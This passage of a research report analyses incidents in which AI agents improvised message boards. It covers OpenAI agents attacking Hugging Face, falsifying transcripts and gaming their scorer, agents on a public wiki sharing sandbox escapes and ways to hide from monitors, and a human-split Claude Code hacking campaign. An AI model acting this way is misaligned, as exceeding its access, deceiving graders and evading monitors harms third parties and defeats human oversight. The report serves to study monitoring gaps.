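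People at OpenAI had noticed the agents' communication much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board during other work. On June 27, responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared software server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked the server out and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. By July 8, agents had a new board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the communication was.

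The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning and actions.

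About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. OpenAI found that 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

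Many agents helped others with no clear benefit to themselves. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results might help the group. Motwani and colleagues argue that rewards can encourage secret collusion, but their argument relies on each agent gaining from it, so it doesn't fully explain this behaviour. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating spread from training in which agents used an approved collaboration tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

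### Readable messages and split files

The agents wrote undisguised messages to each other as folder names on the shared server, in abbreviated English. The first one on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for ideas about a flaw that seemed impossible to exploit. The letters "zz" moved messages to the top of the list that agents saw, which made them easier to find. METR's investigators often needed a lot of context to interpret the messages, while other agents seemed to understand them immediately.

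Fragments of files made up 87% of the entries collected from the board. Each entry had a character limit, so agents split files across entries and usually numbered the fragments. METR identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, or about 179 entries per file. A local monitor reading one entry at a time would mostly have seen random-looking characters, but it would almost certainly have noticed them. METR decoded 4,489 of the files by putting the fragments in order and trying common file formats.

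Each of these fragments contained part of the file, so they were not shares in Shamir's sense. The agents split the file to get around a size limit, not to keep a monitor from reading it, and they posted the fragments in the same place.

Some agents used encryption. METR's list of file types includes 28 files in a format that a common encryption program produces, but METR doesn't discuss what they contained or who could open them. OpenAI describes agents posting stolen credentials in a public place, where other agents downloaded and decrypted them. The agents that decrypted them must have had the key, which is one of the usual requirements for hidden communication.

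In the closest case to a split secret, an agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, encrypted it, cut it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Krawczyk's method also splits the key and gives the fragments to different holders, but OpenAI doesn't mention a split key, and all five parts went to the same dataset. OpenAI also gives no reason for the split, which may have been just a way to upload a large file.

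The agents also agreed on a cryptographic scheme quickly. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages so that others could verify the sender. The first agent posted its public key at 07:33, and 18 more had done so by 09:51. Signatures don't hide messages, but the episode is relevant to how agents might agree on a scheme that does. Unlike the pairs of GPT-4 models in Motwani and colleagues' test, these agents could discuss their choice openly on a channel that nobody was watching. Agents with such a channel might agree on a secret-sharing scheme just as easily.

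### What the agents tried to conceal

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and many looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made a command appear to produce a false result. All of these falsifications were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false results were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. A monitor that relies on similar transcripts may get inaccurate information even if it sees an agent's whole record.

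Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. In the clearest examples of deception, agents wrote innocent-looking descriptions for harmful changes to Hugging Face's systems. In three to six transcripts, an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did.

The agents reasoned so openly that a monitor reading their reasoning could have detected much of this. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that assessment after studying the incident, and the system might do less well on an unfamiliar one.

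### Posts on a public wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a German-language programming wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers, several of them from the independent research group Nightingale Collective, worked from the wiki's public edit history. They could restore most deleted pages but had no access to the agents' reasoning.

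OpenAI agents had to answer a series of timed questions by looking things up online. They were supposed to have read-only access to websites, but they used a public wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that they also shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, although anyone could read the page. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the posts came from 3,700 different self-chosen names over six weeks.

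A moderator noticed the posts early and removed them as spam on June 2, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. Two weeks later, activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ", and one posted a notice in plain English telling others where to look. The deletions gave these agents a reason to disguise their messages, but they responded by making copies that would last longer.

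Von Arx and colleagues had several reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's. The agents identified themselves that way, which is weak evidence alone because anyone can post under any name. The first visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on June 21, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. Visits came from 33 such addresses on June 26. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had discovered the posts and probably intervened. They also think these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

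OpenAI confirmed the main claim the day after the researchers published it. The company said its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

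### A hacking campaign divided by people

Brown and colleagues summarise a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Human attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty victims around the world. A separate program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a computer system or checking whether credentials were valid. Anthropic uncovered the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues' grouping monitor does this automatically across accounts.

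Of the three cases, only this one involved splitting an operation to hide its purpose. People planned the split, so the case shows that splitting is a practical way to misuse agents, but not that agents choose to do this themselves. Anthropic could read the instructions in full, and the attackers hid only the purpose of the tasks.

### How the cases compare

| | Hugging Face attack | Wiki posts | Claude campaign |
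|---|---|---|---|
| Who organised it | Agents | Agents | People |
| Main records | Message board and transcripts with reasoning | Public edit history | Separate agent sessions |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's security alert | Independent researchers' report | Anthropic joined evidence across sessions |
| Form of the messages | Mostly readable, with some encrypted files | Readable | Readable tasks |
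| What was split | Files, mainly because of a size limit | No splitting reported | The operation, to hide its purpose |

These accounts include no reports of messages hidden in innocent-looking text or secrets split with a threshold scheme. The agents in the two OpenAI cases mostly wrote readable messages in places nobody was monitoring properly, so a better decoder would not have helped much. OpenAI needed to know about the channels and act on the warnings it received.

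METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the pattern may be common. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Such behaviour is therefore not unique to OpenAI, but these reports don't establish how often it happens, because nobody knows how many agent runs investigators would have had to search to find every case.

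### What this record would miss

The absence of steganography and secret sharing from these cases is weak evidence that agents don't use them. If agents succeeded in hiding a message, investigators would not know to report it. How much the absence means depends on how likely investigators were to find such messages. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that agents have communicated in this way, and *d* the probability that investigators would have found it if they had. If the investigators find nothing, the probability becomes:

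*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 20%. Finding no such messages lowers *p* to about 2% if investigators would have found them 90% of the time, but only to about 19% if they would have found them 5% of the time.

METR's search was much better suited to finding open messages than hidden ones. It got most of its transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main message board, so that set would not include agents that communicated only through a hidden channel. To check how complete the set was, METR took 100 messages from the board and looked for their authors. It traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a particular agent. This is good evidence that the transcripts cover the board, but the check can't detect messages sent elsewhere.

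The shared server also held about 18.8 million entries that didn't begin with "zz". METR examined these with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they didn't look like intentional communication. This is a reasonable test for open messages, but it could miss good steganography, which is designed not to look like communication.

METR also used an AI model to search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but none of the searches was specifically for messages hidden in ordinary text. The closest one looked for communication outside the main board and found several other channels. An early search for deception missed the false command results that METR later discovered, and a later search aimed at tampering still missed some of them, including those by the agent that had founded the board. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the searching, was also behind about 5% of the agents in the attack,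 and METR says it can't rule out that the model gave a misleading account.

The agents' reasoning makes the absence somewhat more informative. OpenAI found that the models were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scoring program. An agent planning to hide a message might have been equally explicit, so a search of its transcript could have revealed the plan even if the message looked innocent. This applies only to the agents whose transcripts METR had. Those agents also had little need for hidden messages because they already had an open channel that worked, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if they knew a monitor was reading every message.

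Limits on investigation and disclosure also leave gaps in the evidence. OpenAI set the dates that METR could study, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, although agents had been using message boards since May. Senator Blumenthal's office criticised OpenAI in a letter (2026) for limiting the audit. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour largely as a research question, to be reported in research publications. The wiki posts became public because outsiders could find them, and more affected websites came to light once other researchers started looking (Fortune, 2026), but outsiders can't search a company's internal systems in the same way.

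Investigators could measure part of this blind spot by planting hidden messages and split secrets in a set of transcripts, running their usual searches and counting how many they find. This would estimate *d* for those methods of hiding. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports such a test.
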